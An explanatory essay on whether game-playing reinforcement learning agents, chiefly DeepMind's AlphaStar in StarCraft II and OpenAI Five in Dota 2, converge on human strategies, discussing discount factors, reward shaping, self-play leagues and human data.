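# Whether learning agents converge on human-like strategies in games and simulated environments

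## What it means for an agent to play like a human

People who build programs that learn games by trial and error often compare the programs' strategies with those of human players. In StarCraft II, where each player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army, DeepMind's programs at first favoured quick, risky attacks and later put more into their economies. *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the project, likened this change to the way human players had found new strategies over the years since the game came out. In Dota 2, a game between two teams of five, OpenAI's system began with large group fights and later learned to gather resources when it was behind. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reported that the system's style had moved closer to human play.

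The resemblance could come from the games, because any strong player ends up playing that way. It could also come from human knowledge that the designers put into the training, which was quite a lot in both projects.

### How an agent learns a game

A simple invented game can illustrate the terms "rush" and "economic play". Two players each start with one worker and a little money. On every turn, a player buys soldiers or workers, and workers bring in more money on all later turns. Either player may attack on any turn. The side with more soldiers wins, but a defender's soldiers count double. A rush is a very early attack that sacrifices later economic growth, such as buying soldiers from the start and attacking on turn 10. Economic play means spending early resources on future production and fighting later with a larger force, say on turn 40.

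The agent is the program that plays. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that it uses to choose an action from what it observes. Here the network would take in the money, workers and soldiers in view and output a probability for each purchase. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to obtain more reward, a number that the designer attaches to results. The agent plays, and the training procedure then makes the choices that preceded high reward a little more likely. In self-play, the opponent or partner is a current or past copy of the agent, so the opposition improves as the agent does. Imitation learning trains the policy to predict and copy recorded human actions, so a policy trained on a few thousand recordings of people rushing will rush too.

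A sparse reward comes only with the final result, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. It is slow to learn from, since one number at the end has to account for forty turns of decisions. Designers therefore often use reward shaping, which adds rewards for intermediate results such as gathering resources. How they add them matters. A flat bonus for every worker can produce an agent that hoards workers and never attacks. The usual safeguard is a potential φ, a score for how promising a position looks (the lead in workers, say), with a reward only for changes in it:

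shaped reward = original reward + γφ(next position) − φ(current position)

The agent receives a bonus when it takes the lead in workers and loses that bonus when it loses the lead. If φ is zero once the game is over, the discounted bonuses cancel over a whole game, except for a term that depends only on the starting position. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (Straka and Schmid, 2025) uses this form of bonus for the online strategy game Generals.io and notes that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. It can still change which policy the agent finds, because training time is limited.

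The γ in the formula is the discount factor, a number just below 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives to future rewards. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. Suppose the rush wins 60% of the time, on turn 10, and economic play wins 90% of the time, on turn 40. With γ = 0.99, the rush is worth 0.6 × 0.99^10, or about 0.54, and economic play is worth 0.9 × 0.99^40, or about 0.60, so the agent does better with economic play. With γ = 0.95, the values for the same game are about 0.36 and 0.12, so the agent does better with the rush.

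*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a book-length overview, interprets discounting by a factor γ as assuming a chance of 1 − γ that play stops at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.95 learns as if it had about 20 steps left. Early aggression may therefore reflect only a small γ, and a late turn to economic play may result from the designer raising γ during training, as OpenAI (2018) did with its Dota 2 system.

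### Four tests of likeness

"Plays like a human" can mean several things. Four tests keep them apart:

- whether agents reach the same strategies as people;
- whether they find them in the same order;
- whether they form the same concepts;
- whether they can play alongside people.

An agent that learned to drive in a simulator among copies of itself might keep to one side of the road, slow before bends and leave a gap to the car ahead, as people do. If it keeps to the left, it will do well on most comparisons of strategy but drive into oncoming traffic in France, where people drive on the right. It lacks transfer, which means using what it learned in one environment, or with one set of partners, in another.

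An agent may also learn strategies in an order that looks natural, greedy first and patient later, but that many people never complete. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (2025), learning algorithms first learned a short-sighted strategy and only later the optimal one, which deliberately accepts losses along the way. In one pilot, only 7 of 20 human participants learned to accept losses. The pilot was small, though, and some participants were confused by puzzles in which accepting losses was no better than the short-sighted strategy.

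Concepts are the hardest to check, because the researcher has to look inside the network. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, tried this with an agent that had beaten the strongest human players of that game. They examined its attention heads, the parts of the network that weigh which regions of the map bear on a decision, for anything a human player would recognise. Most heads had no clear human reading. One did: its attention settled on the likely position of the hidden enemy base, much as a player would narrow down the possibilities. So an agent can win at the human game while most of its inner workings resist translation into human terms. (A concept spread over many heads would escape this kind of check, so the negative finding is weaker than it sounds.)

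### Where human knowledge enters

An agent's similarity to human players means little unless we know what the agent started with. Designers can start with recordings of human play, human knowledge built into the reward or interface, or the rules alone, though real projects mix these.

DeepMind's StarCraft agents started from recordings. Imitation puts human strategies into the policy before any trial and error begins, and one would then expect to see them in the agent whether or not the game favours them. Seeing them tells us little. Some designers keep the human influence on throughout training, by human regularisation, a penalty for departing from a policy that imitates people. The agent then maximises, roughly,

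expected reward − α × (distance from the imitation policy)

where a large α holds it close to people and α = 0 lets it go. *Reinforcement Learning* gives a general version, in which the reference policy can be anything, including uniformly random play. The human kind appears in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022), on a board game of shifting alliances.

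Designers can also build in human knowledge without recordings, through the reward or the interface. OpenAI's Dota 2 system learned from no human games, but OpenAI built its reward mostly from "metrics humans track", and scripts chose which items the characters bought. Such rewards can steer an agent towards a particular strategy. Straka and Schmid's Generals.io agent, which had also begun with human recordings, turned aggressive in self-play under the sparse reward. When they added a reward for a lead in land, army and castles, it shifted towards building up a material advantage. If this more patient play looked human, the added reward would explain a good part of the resemblance.

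An agent that starts from the rules alone begins with random play and learns only from winning and losing. Any human strategy it develops must come from the game or the learning method, so such agents offer the strongest case for independent rediscovery. Pure cases are rare. The later Generals.io agent of Straka and colleagues used no human games and was rewarded only for the result, but its designers first placed the two bases only two to six cells apart, because a beginner moving at random on the full map hardly ever captures the enemy base. That setup could influence what the agent learns first. In commercial games, people have also adjusted the rules for years with human players in mind.

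Differences from human play, by contrast, are better evidence about the game when the agent began by copying people than when it never had the human habit in question. An agent that started with the habit dropped it because of its results in training.

### What the game settles and what it leaves open

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other side's loss. Its strategies are non-transitive, meaning they beat one another in a circle. Suppose a player chooses rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. An opponent who always plays paper wins half the rounds and loses a quarter. Only an even mix, with each move played a third of the time, cannot be exploited. Two players who both use it are at an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. The even mix also breaks even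 on average against any opponent, regardless of what the opponent has learned or from whom.

A simple version of self-play does not arrive at the even mix, because an agent that always learns the best answer to its own last strategy goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes convergence on optimal strategies as the hope behind self-play, but says this depends largely on how the algorithm produces each new strategy and on whether one looks at the latest strategy or the average of them all. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, standard methods can oscillate in two-player zero-sum games, and adding a penalty of the kind used in human regularisation can make them settle.

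The invented game may well have a cycle of its own. A rush beats a player who buys only workers, a player who buys a few guards first beats the rush, and a player who buys only workers outgrows the one with guards. So when an agent gives up rushing for economic play, the change may be progress or just one step in the cycle, and a researcher who stops the training at that point cannot tell which. DeepMind compared StarCraft to rock-paper-scissors, as a game with no single best strategy.

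In another kind of game, two drivers approach each other and each keeps left or right. Both get 1 if their choices match and 0 if they do not. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) uses this example to illustrate the philosopher David Lewis's 1969 account of convention, which is built on such games. Everyone keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is everyone keeping right. A convention is one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports the philosopher Tyler Burge's view that historical accident decides which convention a society ends up with. However skilled a newcomer is, it cannot work out from the payoffs which side the locals use, so it has to watch them.

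This is why the driving agent from the simulator can drive flawlessly among its copies but be useless in France. An equilibrium strategy for rock-paper-scissors is safe against any opponent, but an equilibrium strategy for driving works only among drivers who share it. Plenty of behaviour falls between these two cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Cailin O'Connor, who treats arbitrariness as a matter of degree, tied to how likely an outcome was to emerge, and expects almost everything to be at least a little conventional. A standard opening in a strategy game, for example, could easily be partly sound strategy and partly custom.

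### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that the structure of a game leads any good learner to the same strategies. In a strategy game, for example, workers gather resources that buy more workers, and this growth compounds for a program as it does for a person. Human players also learn somewhat as a program does in training, since over years they try things, lose, copy whoever beat them and look for counters. The same pressure should therefore produce similar strategies, perhaps in a similar order, because a rush takes less planning than an economy and brings results sooner. *Finding Effective Security Strategies through Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play* (2020) reports that a simulated attacker and defender with no prior knowledge learned policies that reflected common sense and resembled human strategies. The evidence for the resemblance was an inspection of the policies, however,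 which is a loose standard, and when both sides learned at once, training stabilized in some scenarios but not in others.

One reason to expect agents to play differently from people is that human play reflects human bodies, habits and history, which agents lack. A person has two hands, one gaze and a typical visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds. A plan that needs attention in four places at once is therefore bad for a person, though it may be excellent for a program. People also learn from teachers, follow fashions and get tired of experimenting.

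*Learn2Play Bench* (2026) gave students and agents built on language models the same unfamiliar games. The students switched strategies more often, while the agents tended to repeat what had already worked. In games with a fixed layout, the average similarity between consecutive attempts was 0.54 for students and 0.66 for agents. After a worse round, students set a new personal best on the next attempt 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The human figures come from the top three players in each game, and language models are trained on human text, so the results may not apply to the average person or to an agent that knows only the rules.

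*AI Finds A Way* (2026) goes further, claiming that the striking thing about reinforcement learning in games such as Go and chess was that the programs "discarded established human strategies". The claim introduces a collection of anecdotes about surprising discoveries, so programs that played conventionally are unlikely to appear in it. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) is more systematic. It models the board as a network of connected groups and contested areas, and its results suggest that people and programs differ in how they balance local fights against the position as a whole. It also examines how human play changed after the programs arrived. That change complicates later comparisons, because human and program play can grow more alike when people copy the programs, even if the programs have not converged on human strategies.

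The two expectations conflict only in some games. Even someone who believes firmly in structure predicts only that agents will settle on one side of the road, not which side. Even someone who attributes everything to bodies and history should expect a strong enough learner to end up playing rock, paper and scissors about equally often. The two views disagree over games like StarCraft, where the economy follows the same arithmetic for every player and the controls were made for human hands.

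## StarCraft II: from early attacks to economic growth

A StarCraft II player begins with a small base and a few workers. As in the previous section's invented game, the player can spend income on more workers or on soldiers, but here can also buy buildings that unlock better soldiers. A player who loses every building loses the game, so building up an economy without soldiers risks defeat by an early attack. Players can't see the enemy base until they send a unit to look, which they call scouting, so they have to guess how much defence they need.

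Players choose one of three races, Protoss, Terran or Zerg, each with its own units. Protoss has two well-known rushes, or early attacks. In one, the player builds Photon Cannons, stationary guns that normally defend a base, next to the enemy's base. In the other, the player hurries to produce Dark Templars, soldiers that the enemy cannot see without detectors.

### How DeepMind trained AlphaStar

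AlphaStar has two main versions. DeepMind announced the first in January 2019, after it beat the professional players Dario "TLO" Wünsch and Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz 5–0 each. The second, from October 2019, played all three races under tighter limits on its speed and view. Both learned from recorded human games before playing any of their own.

Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) describe the October version in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. They trained a network to predict each human action in 971,000 recordings of players in the top 22%. They also summarized the player's strategy in each recording, including the first 20 units and buildings, so that they could tell the network which opening to play. With imitation training alone, the network ranked above 84% of human players.

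Reinforcement learning came next, with a reward of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Rewards were not discounted, so discounting cannot explain any rushing in this version. Human play still shaped training through human regularisation, and the main agents sometimes received extra reward for following an opening from a human game.

The agents trained in a league, a growing population of current agents and frozen copies of earlier ones. For each race, one main agent learned to beat all opponents. A main exploiter played against the current main agents to find their weaknesses, and two league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. The exploiters did not have to be good all-round players, and DeepMind periodically reset them to the imitation policy. After 44 days the league held almost 900 players.

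A main agent played about half its games against past players, mostly ones it found difficult. Each past player was chosen with a weight of (1 − x)^k, where x was the agent's chance of beating it. With k = 2, a player the agent beat half the time had a weight of 0.25 and one it beat 90% of the time had a weight of 0.01, so the harder one came up 25 times as often. A player the agent always beat was no longer chosen for these games, but returned if the agent began losing to it again.

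### Why rushes lost their value

DeepMind reported that very quick rushes with Photon Cannons or Dark Templars were popular early in the January league, which contained only Protoss agents. The agents later dropped these rushes for other strategies, such as putting extra workers on a base. DeepMind called this change "similar to the way in which players have discovered new strategies".

The comparison with human players is loose. DeepMind gave no win rates for the rushes and did not report when human players adopted or abandoned particular strategies. Its other example of a later strategy, sacrificing two Oracles (a type of flying unit) to disrupt the opponent's workers, does not fit well with a shift toward patient investment.

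Still, there is reason to expect rushes to come first. A rush needs a fairly short run of correct decisions, so agents improve at it quickly through trial and error, and early in training most opponents defend badly. As rushes spread through the league, agents that keep a few guards at home start to win more. Once most opponents can defend, a rusher usually ends up short of resources and loses. Workers then become more worth building, because the agent survives long enough to spend what they gather.

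Some invented numbers show how suddenly the change can come. Suppose a rush wins 90% of games against opponents who cannot defend and 20% against those who can, while an economic plan with a few guards wins 60% against both. If a share p of the opponents can defend, the rush wins

0.9(1 − p) + 0.2p = 0.9 − 0.7p

of its games. This is more than 0.6 as long as p is below about 43%. Defence can improve gradually throughout training, but the best strategy changes all at once when p passes that point. It can also change back. If rushes become rare and agents forget how to stop them, p falls and rushing pays again.

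The result also depends on how well the agent handles a long game. If its economic plan wins only 40% of the time, rushing remains better until about 71% of opponents can defend against it.

The choice of opponents is therefore very important. Vinyals and colleagues tested its effect in a simplified setting with one map, only Protoss and a shorter training run, and rated the agents on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0. A league of main agents alone reached 1540. Adding main exploiters raised the rating to 1693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1824. Naive self-play, in which agents played only the latest versions of one another, did nearly as well as main agents alone, at 1519, but its agents forgot more. Their win rate against the past version they did worst against averaged 46%, compared with about 70% under the other methods. Such agents could easily lose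 their defence against rushes once their opponents stopped rushing.

*TStarBots* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2018), an earlier project from the Chinese company Tencent, trained an agent called TStarBot1 without human recordings and rewarded it only for the final result. The agent played against the game's built-in programs, which have a limited set of fixed strategies and do not learn. It learned to rush, and also to build up its economy and attack later, often from three or four bases. But it tended to prefer a rush with Zerglings, which are fast Zerg soldiers that take few resources to produce. It always beat a hand-written companion program that had no defence against this rush.

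TStarBot1 won 2 of 11 informal games against human players, and it lost consistently once a player noticed that it tended to rush. Sun and colleagues blamed the narrow range of opponents and too little exploration of the advanced units. The experiment fits the explanation above well, although the limited exploration would also have made economic play less rewarding.

Adding more opponents does not always help, either. In *TStarBot-X* (2020), a later attempt to rebuild AlphaStar's league, exploiters that had trained too briefly joined the league in clusters with similar strategies. The main agent's estimates of its chances of winning then shifted sharply.

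*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) analyses the 900 or so agents of AlphaStar's later league and points out that the early ones were almost bound to lose, because every later agent had trained to beat them and they had never trained to defend against later agents. So when an early agent's rush loses inside the league, this is weak evidence that rushing is a bad strategy in StarCraft itself.

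### How much came from human games

According to PC Gamer's *Blizzard will show off Google's Deepmind AI in StarCraft 2* (2019), the game's maker, Blizzard, said that before DeepMind's agent had human replays to copy, it attacked immediately with its workers. It won about half its games against the "Insane" built-in opponent. After DeepMind gave it the replays, it began to play standard economic strategies and to defend against cannon rushes. Blizzard gave few details of the training, but this agent seems to have found early attacks by itself and learned economic play from people.

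Vinyals and colleagues measured the effect of human data on strength, in the same simplified setting as before:

| Training | Rating |
|---|---|
| No human data | 149 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 1020 |
| The same, plus human regularisation | 1400 |
| The same, plus human openings to follow | 1540 |

The agent without human data did worse than the game's "Very Easy" built-in opponent, which scored 418. Reinforcement learning added 464 points to the imitation policy when human regularisation kept the agent close to that policy, but only 84 without it. AlphaStar's strength therefore owed a lot to staying fairly close to human play throughout training.

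Vinyals and colleagues concluded that in StarCraft "discovering novel strategies is intractable with naive self-play exploration methods". In their example, an agent has learned to fight with ground soldiers. If it tries a few flying units, it will use them badly and lose more often, so training pushes it back to ground soldiers. It would have to take thousands of correct steps by chance before flying units helped it win. Learning to build an economy is hard for a similar reason, since extra workers are useless to an agent that cannot yet spend their income well.

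"Intractable" may be too strong a word for StarCraft-like games in general. TStarBot1 learned to build an economy without recordings, but its designers had given it 165 ready-made actions, such as building a new base or collecting minerals, so even random play would sometimes produce a working economy. In the smaller game Generals.io, Straka and colleagues reached superhuman play without human data or a league. The agent with a rating of 149 may have needed only more training or a simpler set of actions.

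These ratings also measure strength, not strategy, so they don't show whether an agent without human data would eventually have moved from rushing to building workers. We cannot clearly check the January account against the later league, because the published chart of what its Protoss agents built leaves out workers.

In DeepMind's account, the January agents moved from rushes towards economic play as they trained against each other. This suggests that economic play worked better against that league once its members had improved. It does not show that the agents would have come up with economic play themselves, because the human recordings already contained both strategies.

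### The dispute over unit control

The January matches started an argument about whether AlphaStar had won through strategy or speed. This matters for convergence because people cannot adopt a strategy that depends on inhuman control of soldiers. Better control also makes each soldier more valuable, which could change how many workers an agent should build. *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, a report on a StarCraft community site, noted that several agents built masses of Stalkers, soldiers that can teleport short distances. It compared some of the agents' manoeuvres to those of extremely fast scripted programs.

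DeepMind attributed the wins to better decisions. AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But these averages reveal little about its speed in the moments that decide a battle. Oriol Vinyals, one of the project's leaders, explained in an online discussion that the program could act at up to 600 actions per minute over five seconds, but only 300 over a full minute. It could therefore save its actions for short bursts.

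Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, examined the recordings of these games and found such bursts. In the second game, MaNa's fastest five seconds reached 615 actions per minute, compared with 495 for AlphaStar. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching between groups of units without giving them new orders, while AlphaStar reached its peak in combat, where nearly every action mattered.

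Korzekwa then looked at 15 games between professionals. Their combat peaks were mostly between 200 and 350 actions per minute, and he found no clear case above about 450. In every game AlphaStar won against MaNa, its combat peak reached nearly 500 or more. Korzekwa judged by eye which actions belonged to combat and was not an expert player, but the gap is large. He concluded that speed had substantially influenced the matches, which seems right.

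DeepMind limited the October version to 22 actions in any five seconds and made it move a camera around the map as people do. In the online games that Korzekwa checked, the program never exceeded 380 actions per minute, and its peaks did not occur during combat. Wünsch, who was working on the project by then, considered the new limits fair.

The speed limits may also have affected what the agents learned. Vinyals and colleagues found that both lowering and raising the allowed speed made agents weaker. They suggested that faster agents may spend more of their training perfecting unit control and less of it learning varied strategies. If so, limits based on human speed may push agents towards a more human range of strategies.

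### Grandmaster, and the return of the rush

The October version played anonymously on Battle.net, the game's official server. It finished with ratings of 6,275 for Protoss, 6,048 for Terran and 5,835 for Zerg, above 99.8% of ranked players and within Grandmaster, the top league. This is a strong result under much fairer conditions, but its opponents did not know whom they were facing and could not prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not measure how easily people could exploit the program in repeated games.

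Professionals disagreed about how human AlphaStar looked. After the January matches, MaNa said that it had used "a very human style of gameplay". In DeepMind's October announcement, another professional, Diego "Kelazhur" Schwimer, described its strategies and style as "entirely its own". The two players were describing different versions, and DeepMind chose both quotations, so neither is strong evidence of how human AlphaStar's play was.

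Commentators who studied the online games were less impressed with the strategy. They said the Zerg agents had fallen back on predictable early attacks that a prepared opponent could stop easily. Good Zerg play relies on scouting what the enemy is building and responding to it, and the critics saw little of this. They also argued that this weakened the Protoss and Terran agents against human Zerg players, because those agents had never practised against a patient Zerg opponent.

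If the critics are right, the shift from early attacks to economic growth described in January reversed for Zerg, one of the three races. One possible reason, illustrated by the invented numbers above, is that agents that play long Zerg games badly gain less from building an economy, so rushing stays attractive even when many opponents can defend against it. The ratings fit the criticism, since Zerg was the weakest race, but they also show that these supposedly easy attacks beat many very good players. The online games came from three stages of training, including the imitation policy before any reinforcement learning, so some of the mistakes that commentators noticed may have come from earlier versions.

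Grandmaster players also easily beat AlphaStar in some of the released games with uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, even though the main agents had been improving against a separate set of test agents, including one trained to cannon rush. Learning to stop a program's rush apparently did not guarantee a defence against a human's. These games also show that strong human players never gave up the cannon rush entirely but kept it as a surprise, which weakens DeepMind's comparison with human history.

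Korzekwa described other habits that strong human players almost never show. The program sometimes trapped itself inside its base with its own buildings, crowded its army into dangerous narrow passages, or stuck with a plan that was clearly failing.

### More recent programs

Nobody seems to have repeated AlphaStar's training at full scale without recordings of human games. In the closest recent work, *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026), language models wrote programs to play StarCraft II. The models received no replays or starting code, though they had learned from human text, and they could test their programs only against the game's built-in opponents. The three finished programs from the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games against the hardest built-in opponent, which cheats.

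Huang and Xiao report how often the programs won but not whether they rushed or built up an economy, so their results cannot show convergence on human strategies. The results do show again how much performance depends on the opponents in training. Astra's programs developed against the "Elite" built-in opponent won at least 12 of 16 games against it, but at most one game in six against the hardest built-in opponent.

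## Dota 2: from group fights to gathering resources

AlphaStar learned to imitate human games before it played any of its own, so it is hard to say which strategies it would have found alone. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play Dota 2 in 2018 and 2019, started with random play and did not train on human games. It still came to play like humans in many respects, but human knowledge entered its training in other ways.

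In Dota 2, two teams of five start in opposite corners of a square map, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Three paths called lanes join the bases, and towers guard them. Weak computer-controlled soldiers called creeps constantly march along the lanes. Killing creeps earns gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which improves a hero's abilities. Players call this farming. Farming makes a team stronger later in the game, but opponents who group up and fight may win before that matters. An evenly matched game takes about 45 minutes.

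### What the agent learned, and in what order

A separate copy of the same neural network controlled each hero, choosing an action 7.5 times a second. The network learned by self-play, with 80% of games against its current version and 20% against past versions so that it could still beat older strategies. This setup was much simpler than AlphaStar's league. The main training run lasted from June 2018 to April 2019 and covered about 45,000 years of play. More than twenty times during the run, OpenAI adapted the trained network to changes in the game or the network itself and then continued training.

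In a June 2018 post, OpenAI described the order in which its agents developed strategies. In the first games, the heroes walked around aimlessly. After several hours of training, they kept to lanes, farmed and fought over the middle lane. After several days, they tried to steal bounty runes (pickups worth gold) from their opponents and moved between lanes to gain an advantage, as people do. With further training, they became good at attacking the enemy's towers as a group of five.

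Berner and colleagues (2019) report that early in training, the agent put large group fights ahead of saving up resources. It either won in under 20 minutes or fell behind and lost a long game. As it improved, it began to give more of the team's resources to its strongest heroes, which is common in human play. It also began to avoid fights when it was behind and gather resources instead.

Farming comes before group attacks in the June post but after group fights in the paper. Both could be true, since the post covers the first days of training and the paper covers a ten-month run. An agent can learn to farm within hours and still spend too much of each game fighting. But neither account includes how often the agent farmed or fought at each stage, and Berner and colleagues call its style "difficult to analyze rigorously".

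The published match results give some support to the paper's account. In August 2018, the agent won three games against strong human teams, all in under 25 minutes, and lost five, all after more than 35 minutes. In October, it beat another team twice in games of over 48 minutes. However, the August wins ended in surrender, which shortened them, and the opponents differed.

Each team has a safe lane, which is easier for it to defend. In the most impressive rediscovery, OpenAI saw the agent repeatedly give up its own safe lane in exchange for control of the opponent's. Professionals had adopted this strategy only in the previous few years. William "Blitz" Lee, a professional commentator, said he had learned it after eight years of play, when a professional team told him about it. Brooke Chan of OpenAI told The Register that the agent had come up with it through self-play (*What does it take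 for an OpenAI bot to best Dota 2*, 2018). None of the rewards OpenAI later published favours one team's safe lane over the other's.

The agent learned skills in a different order from people, though. It was already using this professional strategy when Lee rated its last-hitting, the basic skill of landing the killing blow on a creep, at about the level of a median player.

### Where it still differed from people

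Berner and colleagues list three differences that remained in the final agent:

- It moved heroes between lanes much more often than people do.
- It attacked with heroes that were low on health, when people would usually be cautious, and seemed to judge well when the risk was worth taking.
- It was quicker to use up items and powerful abilities, which people tend to save for a better opportunity.

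The Dota site Dotabuff studied the agent's two games against the world champions and concluded that the agent had mostly converged on the strategies people had developed over 15 years. The agent's constant movement between lanes differed from human play only in degree. Dotabuff pointed out that a professional team, CDEC, had played similarly in 2015 and come second in the game's biggest tournament.

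Dotabuff disagrees with the paper about resources, having found that the agent spread gold and experience more evenly than human teams do so that all five heroes could fight early on. The paper may be comparing the final agent with its earlier versions, while Dotabuff compares it with people. If so, the agent's division of resources had become more like that of human teams but was still more even.

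Some of the differences probably come from what the agent could see and calculate. It received all the visible information at once, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a review of contests between people and programs, quotes a critic who compared the agent to a team with "programmable mice and telepathy". It also lists complaints about the small choice of heroes. The final agent's average reaction time of 217 milliseconds was not far from a person's, but attacking with a nearly dead hero is less risky for a player who knows exactly how much damage each side can do.

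Some of the later resemblance between human and program play may also come from people copying the programs. According to OpenAI, dozens of professionals practised against its earlier one-on-one program, and Lee said everyone had adapted to its fast style.

### Can the discount factor explain the early fighting?

During a training run in 2018, OpenAI raised the discount factor, γ, from 0.998 to 0.9997. This small change had a large effect because the agent made 7.5 decisions a second and the discount applied at every one. A future reward loses half its value after ln(0.5)/ln(γ) decisions, so the change raised this half-life from about 346 decisions (46 seconds) to about 2,310 (just over five minutes).

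If a payoff is ten minutes away, the agent makes 4,500 decisions before receiving it. The table shows how much of a reward of 1 remains after discounting over that delay. The last row uses the highest setting from the main run, which corresponds to a discount factor of about 0.99984.

| Discount factor | Half-life | Value of a reward 1 minute away | Value of a reward 10 minutes away |
|---|---|---|---|
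| 0.998 | 46 seconds | 0.41 | 0.0001 |
| 0.9997 | 5.1 minutes | 0.87 | 0.26 |
| 0.99984 | 9.7 minutes | 0.93 | 0.49 |

Suppose a group fight yields a reward in one minute and farming yields one in ten. With a discount factor of 0.998, the reward from farming has to be about 3,300 times as large for an agent to choose it. With 0.9997, about 3.4 times as large is enough. An agent with the lower discount factor therefore has almost no reason to prepare for a fight ten minutes away.

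Discounting can also favour a quick win over a slow one, as in the invented game of workers and soldiers. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proves that when all games have the same length, discounting a reward given only for success does not change which strategies are best. When games can end early, an agent may prefer an earlier success even if it is no more likely than a later one. Dota 2 games can end early because they stop as soon as a main building falls.

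There is some evidence that gathering needs a long horizon. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent foraged in a small simulated world. The best discount factor rose from 0.938 to 0.969 as the rewards became more spread out, which roughly doubled how far ahead the agent looked. In Dota 2, Berner and colleagues noticed at one stage that their agents stuck together in a single lane and fought anyone who came. They thought this worked better in the short term but worse in the long term, because the team lost the resources in the other lanes.

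The link between the discount factor and the change in style is an inference. When Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled agent with discount factors that gave it longer horizons, it won more often, but they did not report whether it fought less or farmed more.

Grouping up may not be short-sighted. In 2018, OpenAI took the agent's group attacks on towers as a sign of long-term planning, because the heroes gave up gold they could have farmed. The 2019 paper treats a similar habit as a short-term temptation. Some group attacks probably bring a later advantage while others waste time, and the term "group fights" covers both.

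Some of the agent's early aggression may also have been a sensible response to rules that people did not normally play under. In the games of early August 2018, each hero had its own invulnerable courier, a creature that delivers items from the shop. Normally a team shared one courier, which the enemy could kill. According to OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018), the extra couriers led to the agent's "signature high-pressure playstyle", because a steady supply of healing items let its heroes keep attacking when they would otherwise have had to return to base. OpenAI switched to a single courier that month.

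The supply of resources can affect aggression in much simpler games too. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), agents collected apples and could fire a beam to temporarily remove a rival from the game. They learned to use the beam more when apples were scarce.

In the forum discussion *OpenAI Five Benchmark*, one reader asked whether the agent's focus on the early game might be the best way to play. gwern replied that it could be, but that the training method should make long-range planning very hard to learn. If the early focus was a weakness, human teams could survive the first attacks and win later. That fits what happened later that August, when the agent lost two games at The International, the game's biggest tournament. By OpenAI's account, it had a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games.

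But the agent continued to prefer early fighting after its horizon was lengthened. After the match against the world champions in April 2019, Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team* described the agent as preferring short-term strategies. By then, a reward ten minutes away could keep about half its value. A low discount factor probably encouraged the early fighting, but the rules and the rest of the reward also seem to have contributed.

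### Human knowledge in the reward and the scripts

OpenAI's team designed the reward at the start of the project from its knowledge of the game, mostly using measures that human players track. In the published version, winning adds 5 points, destroying an outer tower adds 2.25, each unit of gold adds 0.006, and dying subtracts 1.

The rewards for intermediate results had a large influence on the agent's play. At the start of a 45-minute game, even with the highest discount factor in the table, the 5 points for winning are worth only about 0.2 after discounting, while killing a single creep brings about 0.4 at once. Early in a game, the agent was therefore learning mainly from gold, kills and towers, and only very indirectly from winning. Since it was rewarded for all the gold it earned, we would expect it to learn to farm.

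The reward also favoured the early game directly. OpenAI reduced every reward except the one for winning or losing by 40% for each ten minutes of game time, because the much larger rewards late in the game would otherwise have dominated training. The rewards only loosely followed the potential-based form, which is guaranteed to leave the best policies unchanged, and Berner and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantee did not apply.

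In one accident, setting 128 of the network's numbers to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unmodified version, while its shaped reward stayed about the same. So more wins did not always mean more reward. In a smaller-scale training run that based its reward only on winning or losing, the agent played the early game worse but learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

Another setting determined how much each hero shared in its teammates' rewards. OpenAI raised it during training, from 0.3 to 1 in the main run. At a low setting, each hero gains most by collecting its own gold, but at 1 the reward is the same whichever hero collects it, so the team can give more gold to whoever uses it best. This alone might explain why the agent began to concentrate resources in its strongest heroes.

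OpenAI used scripts to decide which items a hero bought and which abilities it improved first, and varied these choices randomly during training. Some of the variations were based on the items that people usually buy for each hero, the only data from human games that OpenAI used. Since a hero's items help determine whether it is good at fighting or supporting others, the agent inherited part of the human division of roles.

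During training, OpenAI also assigned each hero to certain lanes at random and, until a randomly chosen time in the game, penalised it for leaving them. This discouraged the habit of grouping up in one lane. A test without the assignments suggested that they made little difference to the agent's strength, but it did not compare playing styles. OpenAI had already described the assignments in its June 2018 post, so they cannot by themselves explain a later change.

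The general shift to farming is weak evidence of independent discovery, because human knowledge was built into the agents' rewards and scripts. The exchange of safe lanes is better evidence, because it was neither specifically rewarded nor scripted. Creep blocking, which means walking in front of friendly creeps to slow them down, may also be better evidence. OpenAI had used a special reward to teach it to its one-on-one program, but a later two-on-two agent learned it without one.

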